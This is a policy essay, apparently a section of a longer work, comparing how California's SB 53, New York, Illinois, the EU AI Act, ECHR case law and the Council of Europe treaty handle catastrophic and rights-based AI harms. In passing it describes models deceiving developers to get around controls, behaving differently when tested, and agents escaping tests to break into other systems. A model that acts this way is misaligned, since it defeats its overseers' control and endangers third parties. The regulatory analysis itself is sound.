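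The definition's wording on human oversight leaves a gap. If a criminal directs a model through each step of an attack on a hospital network and 60 patients die, the attack seems to fall outside the definition because a human supervised it. The same attack by an agent acting alone would qualify. The definition also excludes help with a conventional bomb, however many victims there are.

SB 53 makes three exceptions. Developers can disregard information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exception partly meets CDT Europe's demand to count only the danger that AI adds. Developers can also disregard the lawful activities of the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

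SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines what developers have to plan for. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. But they choose their own capability thresholds and safeguards, and SB 53 does not forbid them to release a dangerous model.

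The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the invented example above, the company refused to spend $200 million on a precaution because the possible loss of $50 billion was too small to justify it, so a $1 million fine would hardly change its decision. Supporters of these laws cannot consistently argue that liability deters too little and then rely on that penalty alone. Publicity may deter more, since a company that breaks its published promises risks its reputation, and its employees have legal protection if they report a serious danger.

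The threshold for reporting is lower. Developers must report any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person, normally within 15 days. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is a separate question whether these rules cover an agent that escapes during testing and injures no one.

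### The thresholds in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 people, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the Act now has the same definition as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definition in Illinois's SB 315 "virtually identical" to the other two.

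| Law | People killed or seriously injured | Property damage | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Replaced before taking effect |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

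An earlier draft of California's SB 53 also set a higher figure, requiring more than 100 victims, according to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Two legislatures started near 100 and ended at 50, so the number looks like a political choice rather than a calculated one. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but it does not have to review the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

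The laws differ more in their duties than in their thresholds. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a bill that the state senate passed, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. California does not require such an audit.

### What falls below the threshold

Suppose a frontier model repeatedly escapes its users' control and interferes with equipment in forty hospitals, months apart, and 30 patients die each time. The total is 1,200 deaths, but no single incident kills more than 50 people, so the threshold is never met. One accident in which the model seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would meet it. A lawyer might argue that forty failures with the same cause are a "single incident", which SB 53 doesn't define, but this would be hard to maintain for events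 spread over several years.

The example is less damning than it looks. The developer would have to report each of the forty incidents, because a loss of control had killed someone. Precautions against an escape that could kill 51 people will also prevent many smaller escapes. TechSpot joked that, under Anthropic's draft bill, 49 deaths and $999 million of damage would apparently be no problem, but the same joke could be made about any numerical limit. The more serious problem is that applying such an exact threshold depends on a forecast, and no test of a model is precise enough to distinguish 51 potential deaths from 49.

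Precautions against escape do not prevent other harms. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes discrimination by hiring software, however many applicants it affects. The Dutch benefits scandal would also fall outside it, because the tax authorities' model was not a frontier model. The death of the boy in the Character.AI case would not have counted either. Mass surveillance kills nobody directly, and SB 53 expressly excludes it if the federal government carries it out lawfully. A slow loss of trust in courts or elections involves no incident that anyone could quantify.

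This list includes much of what Bengio and colleagues fear, since they warn of social injustice, mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance as well as rogue systems. Even loss of control is only partly covered. A law about catastrophe can miss one that happens slowly, because a society that gradually hands its important decisions to AI might never experience a "single incident".

The narrow definition still has advantages. A company can tell from its computing records and accounts whether the law applies to it. SB 53 also leaves other legal duties in place, so a victim of discrimination keeps existing legal protections. And if a government is given the power to block a product, as Amodei proposes, a short list of permitted reasons makes that power harder to abuse.

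### The objection from uncertainty

Critics reply that nobody knows enough about these dangers to legislate on them, because the probability of an AI catastrophe is unknown. If a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm and the yearly chance of one is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $10 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected harm is $10 billion a year. Informed people's estimates of the chance differ by at least that much, and there are no past cases to show who is right.

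Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed this objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They regard a catastrophic loss of control as a speculative risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is greater than zero. They would rather make society better able to withstand attacks and accidents from any source. In their view, restricting who may build powerful models could make matters worse by concentrating power in a few companies whose failures would then affect everyone.

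Carey makes a related criticism, that the EU's rules on systemic risk institutionalise uncertainty. On this view, a law can require regular assessments and reports on a danger that nobody can measure, yet leave it no better understood. The routine may even create false confidence if officials and the public take a completed assessment as proof of safety.

Supporters concede much of this. Bengio and colleagues write that tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model may show it in a slightly different setting or after further training. Advanced models might also behave differently when tested. A pass is therefore much weaker evidence than a failure. Bengio and colleagues conclude that regulators should demand wide safety margins and that developers should have to prove their case. The critics conclude instead that the assessments may mislead.

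Their main answer is to make duties depend on what a model can do. Strict rules would take effect automatically when a model reached a set level of ability, and would relax if progress slowed. Lawmakers would not have to agree in advance on how likely disaster is. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, few models will ever trigger the strict rules, and developers of weak models can easily show that their models are safe. The approach works only if tests detect the ability in time. The state laws avoid that problem by deciding which models are covered based on computing power, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller models might pose catastrophic risks later.

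Slow adoption limits the harm from AI that hospitals, banks and employers have to buy and install, but an agent that escapes from a developer's own test could cause harm without anyone adopting it.

The events of 2026 have weakened the objection, though more for some dangers than for others. In June Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" with its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. He claimed less about other threats, writing that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might not be far behind. Later that summer, agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems, so it is no longer speculative that a frontier model can do this. But none of these events shows how likely such an attack is to kill dozens of people, and they provide no evidence about biological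 weapons.

The less a law demands of developers, the less evidence it needs to justify it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents. These are small burdens that produce the information critics find lacking, so the law is easy to defend even if catastrophe is unlikely. A power to stop a release needs better evidence, since a mistaken decision could delay a useful product by months. Lifland accepts that officials would have to make contested judgements, given the present state of risk assessment, but still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the dangers of their own work.

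## The objection that rights cannot be managed as risks

Under both the AI Act and the laws on catastrophic risk, companies estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, then try to reduce it. Some legal scholars and digital-rights campaigners accept this method for explosions and poisonings but reject it for rights. In their view, a law that aims to keep the risk to fundamental rights at an acceptable level rests on a confusion, because it treats a legal boundary as a quantity.

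The idea of a "risk to a right" is older than the AI Act. In a conference paper, Gellert, Rommetveit and van Dijk found it in the European Commission's 2012 proposal for a data protection law, which required an impact assessment when handling personal data posed specific risks to people's rights and freedoms. They warned in *A risk to a right?* (2016) that merging risk and rights could change the meaning of both in unpredictable ways. Leufer, Hidvegi and Zornetta argue in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that the AI Act moved further from rights than data protection law had, and that this weakened its protection of human rights.

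### The argument in steps

Risk management is a way of making trade-offs. A safety engineer compares the probability and severity of different accidents, spends money where it prevents the most harm, and accepts the remaining risk because removing it would be impossible or too expensive. A factory that halves its accident rate has done well, even though some workers still get hurt.

Rights seem to work differently from risks. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that rights follow a "binary logic": an activity is either legal or illegal. Following the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, he accepts that violations differ in scale and in how blameworthy they are, but denies that they can simply be ranked from trivial to serious. He adds that risk analysis usually looks at society as a whole, so a terrible harm to one person can disappear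 in the average.

The law allows some interference with most rights, and courts decide how much by applying a proportionality test. A judge asks whether the interference serves a legitimate aim, whether it can achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would also achieve it, and whether the burden on the person is out of proportion to the benefit. The judge hears both sides, gives reasons and has no stake in the result.

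Under the AI Act, a provider has to decide whether the remaining risk its product poses to people's rights is "acceptable". If "acceptable" means lawful, the provider is judging the legality of its own product, which is a court's job. If it means something else, a provider could meet the standard and still violate someone's rights. Article 82 allows for this possibility by letting authorities order changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to fundamental rights.

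People who accept this argument disagree about the remedy. Leufer, who works for the digital-rights group Access Now, and his co-authors regret the move away from rights. Ebers thinks risk-based regulation is the right approach to AI in general, and wants the Act to follow it more consistently by counting the benefits of AI as well as the harms. He also notes that the Act gives individuals few rights, namely to complain to an authority and to ask for an explanation of some decisions. CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, supported his research, which he describes as independent.

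### What Articles 9 and 27 require

Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a risk management system that covers a product's whole life. The requirement applies to hiring systems from December 2027. Providers must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for proper use and foreseeable misuse, and update the estimates with data from products already on the market. They must then reduce the risks, starting with design changes as far as technically feasible, until the remaining risk is acceptable.

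Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, find it unclear how a software company should make that last judgement. Most providers of systems for the listed sensitive uses may assess their own compliance, and nobody independent has to check the result before sale, except for certain biometric systems. A national authority normally steps in only when it has reason to suspect a problem.

Most providers will probably rely on technical standards, which the European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing at the Commission's request. The law presumes that a product meeting these standards complies with the Act, so the standards will largely determine what "acceptable" means. Smuha and Yeung "seriously doubt" that anyone can turn fundamental rights into such standards. CENELEC's rules require objectively verifiable requirements and test methods. Whether an interference with a right is justified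 depends on the people and circumstances involved, so an inspector can't measure it the way they can measure how much of a chemical leaks from a toy. The committees also consist mainly of engineers and computer scientists, who rarely know human rights law.

Their evidence that self-assessment fails comes from physical products. Over two years, regulators and companies recalled toys 9 to 20 times as often in the EU, where manufacturers can certify their own toys, as in the United States, which requires independent testing. The comparison is only suggestive, since European inspectors may also look harder. Their other example shows that outside certification can fail too. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone, and about 40,000 women in France received them. A reputable German certifier had approved the company after auditing its quality management, but was not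 required to inspect the implants. Similarly, a provider's Article 9 paperwork could be in order even though its hiring tool discriminated.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public authorities, private companies that provide public services, lenders and some insurers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The deployer has to describe how, how often and for how long it will use the AI system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and what specific harm they could suffer. It also has to explain how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The deployer reports the results to the national authority, and a summary goes into a public database, with exceptions for policing, migration and asylum.

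A deployer usually knows more than the provider about the people a system will affect. But the Act exempts ordinary private employers from assessing how their hiring tools affect rights, so the only such assessment under the Act comes from the provider. The provider may not know which jobs its customers will use the tool to fill or who will apply. Data protection law will often require the employer to do its own assessment, but that assessment focuses on how personal data is handled.

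### A hiring tool that rejects more women

Suppose that 100,000 qualified people, half of them women, apply for jobs through the same hiring tool in one year. The tool mistakenly rejects 12% of the women and 8% of the men:

women: 50,000 × 0.12 = 6,000 mistaken rejections

men: 50,000 × 0.08 = 4,000 mistaken rejections

difference: 2,000.

A gap of four percentage points among so many applicants is about 21 times its standard error, so chance cannot explain it. If the tool treated women as it treats men, 2,000 more women would get through.

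The provider finds a fix that lowers the rate for women to 10%. The gap falls to two points and the extra rejections to 1,000 a year. A risk manager would call this a success. Closing the rest of the gap would mean rebuilding the tool for €5 million, or €5,000 for each extra rejection avoided in the first year. The provider might decide it could do more good with the money elsewhere and record the remaining 1,000 rejections a year as an acceptable risk.

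A judge applying EU discrimination law would approach the same facts differently. A practice that looks neutral but puts women at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, unless the employer can show that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Halving the gap does not show this. The judge would ask why the tool still rejects more qualified women than qualified men, and whether the employer could have selected people in a less harmful way. The €5 million alone would not justify the practice, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Hill and Stapleton* (1998) that an employer cannot justify sex discrimination solely because avoiding it would cost more.

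The fix might even strengthen the legal claims of women who were rejected before it was made. The provider halved the gap, which shows that half of it was avoidable, and an employer would find it hard to argue that an avoidable disadvantage was necessary.

The legal approach still depends on statistics, because nobody can say which women make up the 2,000. Of the 6,000 women whom the tool mistakenly rejected, 4,000 would have been rejected even at the men's rate. The chance that any one of them was rejected because of the gap is therefore 2,000 out of 6,000, or one third. After the fix, it is 1,000 out of 5,000, or one fifth. EU law partly solves this problem by requiring the employer to prove that there was no discrimination once a claimant has established facts that suggest it. But the most useful fact for the claimant would be the gap itself, and somebody has to measure it.

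The choice of measure matters too. The provider could instead have halved the gap by raising the rate for men from 8% to 10%. The tool would then mistakenly reject 11,000 qualified people a year instead of 10,000, and no woman would be better off. The first fix lowers the total to 9,000. A provider that measures only the size of the gap would consider the two fixes equally good.

### Courts also weigh

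The weakest step in the critics' argument is the claim that rights are binary. Judges reach a binary verdict by weighing matters of degree. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the Court of Justice considers how serious an interference is when deciding whether it is proportionate. Similarly, the judge in the hiring example has to decide whether a gap of two points is large enough to be a "particular disadvantage". Courts also put a monetary value on violations. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU.

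Proportionality is still stricter than multiplying probability by severity. A judge asks whether a milder measure would have worked, and an interference with a right can fail that test however large its benefits are. Some rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no balancing.

Gellert gives another reply, arguing that rights-based laws also manage risks. They do so once, at the outset, whereas risk-based laws adapt the rules to each situation. On this view, the two approaches differ in who weighs the competing interests and when. Amnesty International's proposed ban on using nationality in fraud scores is an example of the rights-based approach. If lawmakers adopted it, they would have done the weighing in advance, and no tax office could reopen the question by pointing to the money it hoped to save.

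This still leaves the complaint that providers take over a judge's task. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises the EU's institutions, partly answers it by distinguishing risks from violations. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats a risk to a right as any potential interference with it. Companies can assess such risks, but only a court can decide whether there has been a violation. Similarly, a company that asks its lawyers whether a planned dismissal is legal does not take over the court's role, because the dismissed worker can still sue.

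But the method that FRA recommends comes close to a judge's reasoning. The company describes the system, identifies the people it may affect, and assesses and reduces the harm to each right. It then asks whether the interference is necessary and whether the remaining risk is acceptable given the benefits. This is a shortened proportionality test that the company applies to its own product. The comparison with a dismissal also fails in an important respect, because a dismissed worker knows what has happened to her, while a woman whom the tool filtered out may never learn that it was used. FRA itself concludes that self-assessment works properly only alongside independent bodies with enough money and expertise to check it.

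A test from British safety law could limit the company's discretion. Under this test, known as "as low as reasonably practicable", a company has to keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose each mistaken rejection costs a woman €3,000 in lost earnings. Rebuilding the hiring tool would then prevent €3 million of harm in the first year at a cost of €5 million. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test for that year, the provider could refuse. Under the British test, it would probably have to pay, because €5 million is not grossly out of proportion to €3 million.

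Ebers distinguishes between reducing risk until the cost becomes unbearable and balancing risk against cost, and he places the AI Act in the second category. The British test is closer to the first, so adopting it would require providers to reduce risk further. But it would still let a company stop because of cost, which *Hill and Stapleton* does not allow when cost is the only reason. The test is therefore useful for judging how much effort a provider owes, but less so for judging whether the remaining gap is lawful.

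### Scoring harm to rights

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act already combines rights and risk in two steps. The first weighs a system's potential harm to rights against its purpose, which gives the risk it would pose without regulation. The second weighs that risk against the burden of regulation on companies and authorities. Depending on the result, the law bans the system, attaches duties to it or leaves it alone. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical and safety purposes, which can justify greater interference with rights.

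This is a reasonable interpretation of the Act, but a generous account of how it was written. Ebers found no official document explaining how legislators chose the sensitive uses on the high-risk list, and he regards the categories as a political compromise. Gasiola and colleagues likewise report that no official method for calculating risk has appeared, from the Commission's original impact assessment to its recent guidelines.

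Any such method must express severity. Multiplying severity by probability requires a common unit, and the Commission conceded in its impact assessment that it could not express the effect on fundamental rights in money. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking severity instead, with levels such as low, medium, high and very high. This places one harm above another without measuring how many times worse it is. Courts already help build such a ranking each time they decide that one right outweighs another.

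They also think that the Act puts severity first, meaning that a regulator asks how grave the harm would be and estimates its probability only if the harm is grave enough. If a system had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining someone's life, multiplying severity by probability could give it a negligible score, but a regulator who looked at severity first would examine it. This approach fits the Act's bans, some of which apply however rarely the harm occurs. It also partly answers Ebers's worry that averages hide terrible harm to individuals.

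It is less helpful for the hiring tool, where the harm to each person is moderate and the number of people is large. Much then depends on whether the probability is calculated for one applicant or for all of them. A qualified woman who applies once faces an extra 4% chance of a mistaken rejection, which may sound tolerable. The chance that the tool will wrongly cost at least one woman an interview during the year is practically 100%. Both figures are correct, but a provider would rather report the lower one.

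A provider could also lower its risk estimate by collecting as little data as possible. Under the simplest statistical approach, a harm that nobody has recorded has a probability of zero, so its calculated risk is also zero, however severe the harm would be. Gasiola and colleagues call such manoeuvres "risk hacking" and recommend requiring estimates under several definitions of probability. Providers have a motive to do this because Article 6(3) lets them take some systems off the high-risk list if they judge that the systems pose no significant risk. A tool that ranks job applicants would be hard to remove in this way, but its provider could still understate the risks when assessing them under Article 9.

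Gasiola and colleagues therefore defend the idea of scoring harm to rights but share the critics' concern about letting providers choose the method. A standard that defined probability and specified which groups to compare would remove much of that choice. Providers would still have to judge whether a two-point gap is justified, since that depends on what the employer needs and what other tools are available.

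### What companies do in practice

FRA's study gives some idea of how well prepared companies and public bodies are to make these judgements. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, researchers held 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eleven were with providers, ten with deployers, five with organisations that were both, and twelve with outside experts. The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. The researchers promised interviewees anonymity and asked them about the system's purpose, development and any assessment of it. They also spoke to 18 members of the public.

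None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Many also knew about bias, which FRA counts as progress since its similar 2020 study, but they did not always act on it. One employer had measured bias by gender and age in its hiring system but had not changed any process or policy as a result. One provider had not written guidelines on rights because too few customers had shown interest.

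Other rights hardly came up. Nobody interviewed about employment mentioned the right to engage in work, and nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education. A provider of software that detects asylum seekers' dialects saw no risk to the right to asylum, but later said that the results might influence the decision. An expert explained that if the software fails to recognise a dialect, officials will presume that the applicant is lying.

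People also disagreed about whether a tool used to assess prisoners' behaviour was biased. The organisation using it said two audits had found no bias in its variables, but an expert told the researchers that it appeared to give systematically higher risk scores to Roma prisoners. FRA did not settle the question, and on the critics' view no audit of variables could resolve it. A tool can treat Roma prisoners worse without using ethnicity as an input, and whether the difference is justified is a legal question.

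Several people working on hiring wanted clearer instructions on how to measure bias. One said of the choice between measures, "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories." The data needed to test for bias could also be missing. CVs often leave out ethnicity, so one provider used nationality as a rough substitute. A company trying to respect its applicants' privacy could therefore be unable to prove that it treated them equally.

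These findings support the critics' doubts about leaving such judgements to companies, but they are weaker evidence about the AI Act itself. The sample was small, and FRA says it does not represent all providers and deployers. The high-risk duties did not yet apply, the technical standards were unfinished, and the AI Office was still working on its template for Article 27. Many interviewees said they would use a template or questionnaire if they had one. But people who agree to discuss rights with an EU agency may well be more conscientious than average, so the study could make practice look better than it is.

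A rough assessment could still be worth making. One expert on AI in employment said that nobody seemed to have asked whether the system behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal violated fundamental rights, and that if they had, they would probably have decided not to use it. That problem was visible in the list of risk factors. The two-point gap in the hiring example can be found only by counting thousands of rejections, and a court may still have to decide whether it is lawful.

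## The case for one law covering both

Two arguments support covering biased hiring software and AI agents that escape human control in the same law. The legal argument is that the right to life already obliges European governments to act against some deadly dangers before anyone dies, so a law based on rights can also deal with catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that everyday harms from AI could accumulate until a society collapses, so a law that ignored them would neglect one way a catastrophe could happen.

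### The duty to protect life

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states, protects the right to life. It limits when officials may kill, and the European Court of Human Rights also reads it as imposing a duty, known as a positive obligation, to protect people from dangers that others create. The Court's leading judgment on hazardous activities, *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), concerned a rubbish tip in Istanbul.

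In May 1991 experts reported that methane could explode at the rubbish tip and that nobody had taken precautions. The gas exploded in April 1993, and the waste buried houses in the slum below. Thirty-nine people died, including nine close relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız, who brought the case.

The Court held that the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to the people living nearby, and so had to take the measures necessary and sufficient to protect those people. The authorities could have afforded a system to extract the gas, and they had not properly warned the residents. Turkey could not excuse itself by pointing out that the residents had built their houses illegally.

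A state also has a broader duty to have laws and institutions that deter threats to life, even before anyone reports a particular danger. For dangerous activities, the Court said that these rules must cover licensing, operation, security and supervision, and must make operators take practical precautions. According to the summary by InforMEA, a United Nations database on environmental law, the duty applies to any activity that could endanger life, "whether public or not". After a fatal accident, the state must also hold those responsible to account. The Strasbourg court found a further violation because a Turkish court had given two mayors suspended fines worth less than €10 each.

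The Court limits these duties so that they do not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on governments. A state can comply with Article 2 even if people die in an accident it could not reasonably have prevented.

### A danger spread over decades

The methane threatened identifiable people in one place, whereas climate change threatens almost everyone, over decades, and no single government causes it or can stop it. In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the Court ruled on a complaint by an association of older Swiss women and four individual women that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change.

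The association won. In *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases*, the Court says it found a right to effective state protection from the serious effects of climate change on people's lives, health and quality of life. It based this right on Article 8, which protects private and family life. Switzerland had missed earlier emissions targets and had no adequate plan for later ones. A state must set targets and a timetable and act in time, but it has wide discretion over how to meet the targets.

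The four women lost because the Court did not accept that they were victims. To qualify, an individual must have particularly intense exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for protection. The Court set this threshold especially high to keep out complaints that anyone may bring on behalf of the public (*actio popularis*). It let the association sue under separate criteria, partly because climate change affects so many people and demands collective action.

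International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* also notes that the Court did not rule on Article 2, the right to life. The Court did explain that Article 2 would apply where there is a "serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life" that is reasonably close in time to the harm. The ruling did not settle what Switzerland had to do. The government's report on its compliance was contested, and the Committee of Ministers, the body of governments that supervises the Court's judgments, then scrutinised it.

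### Applying the duty to an AI developer

No judgment of the Court applies this doctrine to a frontier AI model, so its reach has to be inferred. The doctrine can apply even when the developer is a private company, because the state's duty covers private activities too. The state has to carry out that duty by regulating the company, and the Court cannot order the developer to do anything. The Convention does not bind the United States, where several leading developers are based and where the Supreme Court has generally refused to find a constitutional duty to protect people from private violence. Within the EU, the Charter gives the right to life at least the same meaning as the Convention does, so the doctrine is relevant to what "fundamental rights" means in the AI Act.

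The uncertain probability is a bigger obstacle. But suppose a developer's tests show that its agent can take over a hospital's equipment, the developer keeps running it on internet-connected machines, and a regulator has read the results. This would be much like the rubbish tip, with a written warning about a particular hazard, a known operator and a cheap precaution. If patients then died, the government would struggle to explain why it had done nothing.

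Suppose the regulator has only a forecast that some later model might escape human control and kill very large numbers of people. Informed estimates of the probability differ by a factor of a thousand or more. The threat is hardly "sufficiently ascertainable", and nobody can say when it would happen. In the Swiss case, the Court could rely on decades of climate science and on emissions treaties that Switzerland had joined, but it has nothing comparable for loss of control.

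Multiplying probability by severity would not help a claimant much. A 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone in a country of 50 million people gives

0.001 × 50,000,000 = 50,000 expected deaths.

A cost-benefit analyst would treat this as an enormous risk, but a judge applying Article 2 asks whether the danger was real and immediate and whether the authorities knew of it. The Court has never set a numerical probability for either question.

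The broader duty to have protective laws is more promising because it does not depend on a warning about a particular model. A claimant would have to show that developing frontier models is a dangerous activity, like running a waste tip. The escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026 support that claim only indirectly, since the agents are not known to have killed anyone. But governments can no longer say they were unaware of such escapes.

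The words "ought to have known" may be the most useful part of the doctrine, because a government can't easily rely on its ignorance of a risk if it never asked about it. This gives states a good reason to require developers to test their models and report the results, even while the probability of disaster is unknown. It is a much weaker reason for a pause or a ban, which would need evidence that milder measures were inadequate.

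The doctrine does not require a government to put all of this in one statute either. States choose their own means, so a country with one law on discrimination and another on frontier models could satisfy the Court. But the case law does show that a law based on rights can apply before anyone has been harmed, though critics of such laws sometimes assume otherwise.

### How ordinary harms could add up

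An existential catastrophe usually means human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause one. The "decisive" view is that it happens through a single overwhelming event, such as an AI system far more capable than people seizing control. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". The "accumulative" view is that many smaller harms gradually weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived destroys it.

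The smaller harms are the ones that people usually file under AI ethics, including manipulation, insecure software, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. Her argument has four steps:

1. AI causes many separate harms of these kinds.
2. The harms reinforce each other and weaken institutions faster than people can repair them.
3. The society passes a threshold beyond which it can no longer absorb a serious shock.
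4. A shock arrives, and the society never recovers.

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows what the argument depends on. Let a society's resilience R start at 100, and let a shock of size 60 destroy any society whose resilience is below 60. Each year, AI-related harm removes h points and repair restores r, so that after t years

R = 100 − (h − r)t.

If harms remove 5 points of resilience a year and repair restores 3, resilience falls from 100 to 58 after 21 years, and the society would not survive the shock. If repair restores 5 points a year, resilience stays at 100 and the same harms never lead to collapse. The number of harms matters less than whether courts, journalists, engineers and voters can repair the damage as fast as it occurs.

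There is ample evidence that AI already causes or worsens some of these harms, as it did in the Dutch benefits scandal. Dutch society has been repairing the damage, but slowly and badly. Its institutions survived, although some of the affected parents may never trust the tax office again.

The evidence that harms reinforce each other is weaker. Stolen personal data makes fraud easier, and people who expect fabricated videos may stop believing real ones. Such links between two or three harms are plausible, and researchers can study them, but they don't show that institutions are weakening faster than they recover.

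The evidence that a whole society can cross a threshold into lasting collapse is mostly analogy. Ecologists have shown that a shallow lake polluted with fertiliser can suddenly turn from clear to murky and stay murky even if the pollution falls, but nobody can run that experiment on a country. History also gives some reason to doubt that collapse would be permanent. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and most of the kingdoms it struck survived. Damage from AI could still be different if it hit many countries at once, or if people had handed over so many tasks that they no longer knew how to do them.

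Kasirzadeh's distinction is therefore more useful for deciding what regulators should watch than for estimating the chance of extinction. It draws attention to the gradual loss of control that California's SB 53 does not cover. A regulator who applied it would collect reports of small failures and look for connections between them.

Her argument covers some ordinary harms better than others. It applies best to attacks on elections, courts or power grids, because these weaken the institutions that repair other damage. Hiring software that wrongly rejects 2,000 women probably does not make collapse more likely. The law should still forbid it, because those women lost interviews they deserved. Defending rules against discrimination only as a way to prevent extinction gives them a weaker basis than they already have.

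### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, the Strasbourg court's parent organisation, has drafted a treaty broad enough to cover both kinds of harm. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires states to ensure that activities involving an AI system, from design to retirement, are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States must assess and reduce risks, give affected people enough information to challenge decisions, and provide a way to complain. They must also consider whether some uses call for a ban or moratorium.

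The treaty requires measures to reflect the "severity and probability" of harm, but it does not sort systems into risk levels as the AI Act does. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) shows that the first draft had such levels and that the negotiators soon removed them. Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, does not think the lack of levels necessarily weakens the treaty, since companies can dispute whether their systems are high-risk under the AI Act.

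The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) addresses catastrophic risk mostly by implication. It lists among the texts that inspired the negotiators the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments at the British summit of November 2023 warned of catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. But the dangers it describes are mainly discrimination, damage to democracy and repression by states. The passage closest to loss of control says that human oversight should, where appropriate, include built-in limits "that cannot be overridden by the system itself", but it appears in a discussion of decisions that affect people's rights, such as a decision on benefits.

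The treaty also creates no new human rights obligations, so when AI endangers life, the human rights duties that apply are those states already have, including those in the rubbish tip case. The treaty does not cover research and development until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test that could let an agent into a hospital's computers would seem to meet that condition. The treaty excludes national defence altogether, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

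The negotiators weakened the draft in other ways. Early versions would have regulated companies directly and given individuals specific rights, such as human review of a decision. Stoyanova found that both provisions were gone by July 2023. The final text lets each state choose between applying the treaty's principles to private companies and taking "other appropriate measures". She also recalls that a preparatory study had identified four gaps in existing law, two of which concerned harm to society as a whole and harm that crosses borders. Most of the treaty's provisions deal with the other two, the need for clearer obligations and for principles specific to AI, so the gaps that matter most for catastrophe received less attention.

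The treaty is not in force, because it needs five ratifications, at least three from members of the Council of Europe. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Only the EU, which is not a member of the Council of Europe, had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The EU declared that it would apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act, so ratification changes little for companies operating there. Norway has promised to apply the treaty's principles to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

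Once the treaty takes effect, a conference of the states that have joined will review how they carry it out, according to the Council of Europe. The treaty provides for no court or fines. Stoyanova expects its principles to guide the interpretation of human rights law, which may be its main influence on the Strasbourg court.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has gone further by putting duties about both kinds of harm into a law that binds companies. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the Act promotes the country's AI industry, and the rest regulates it.

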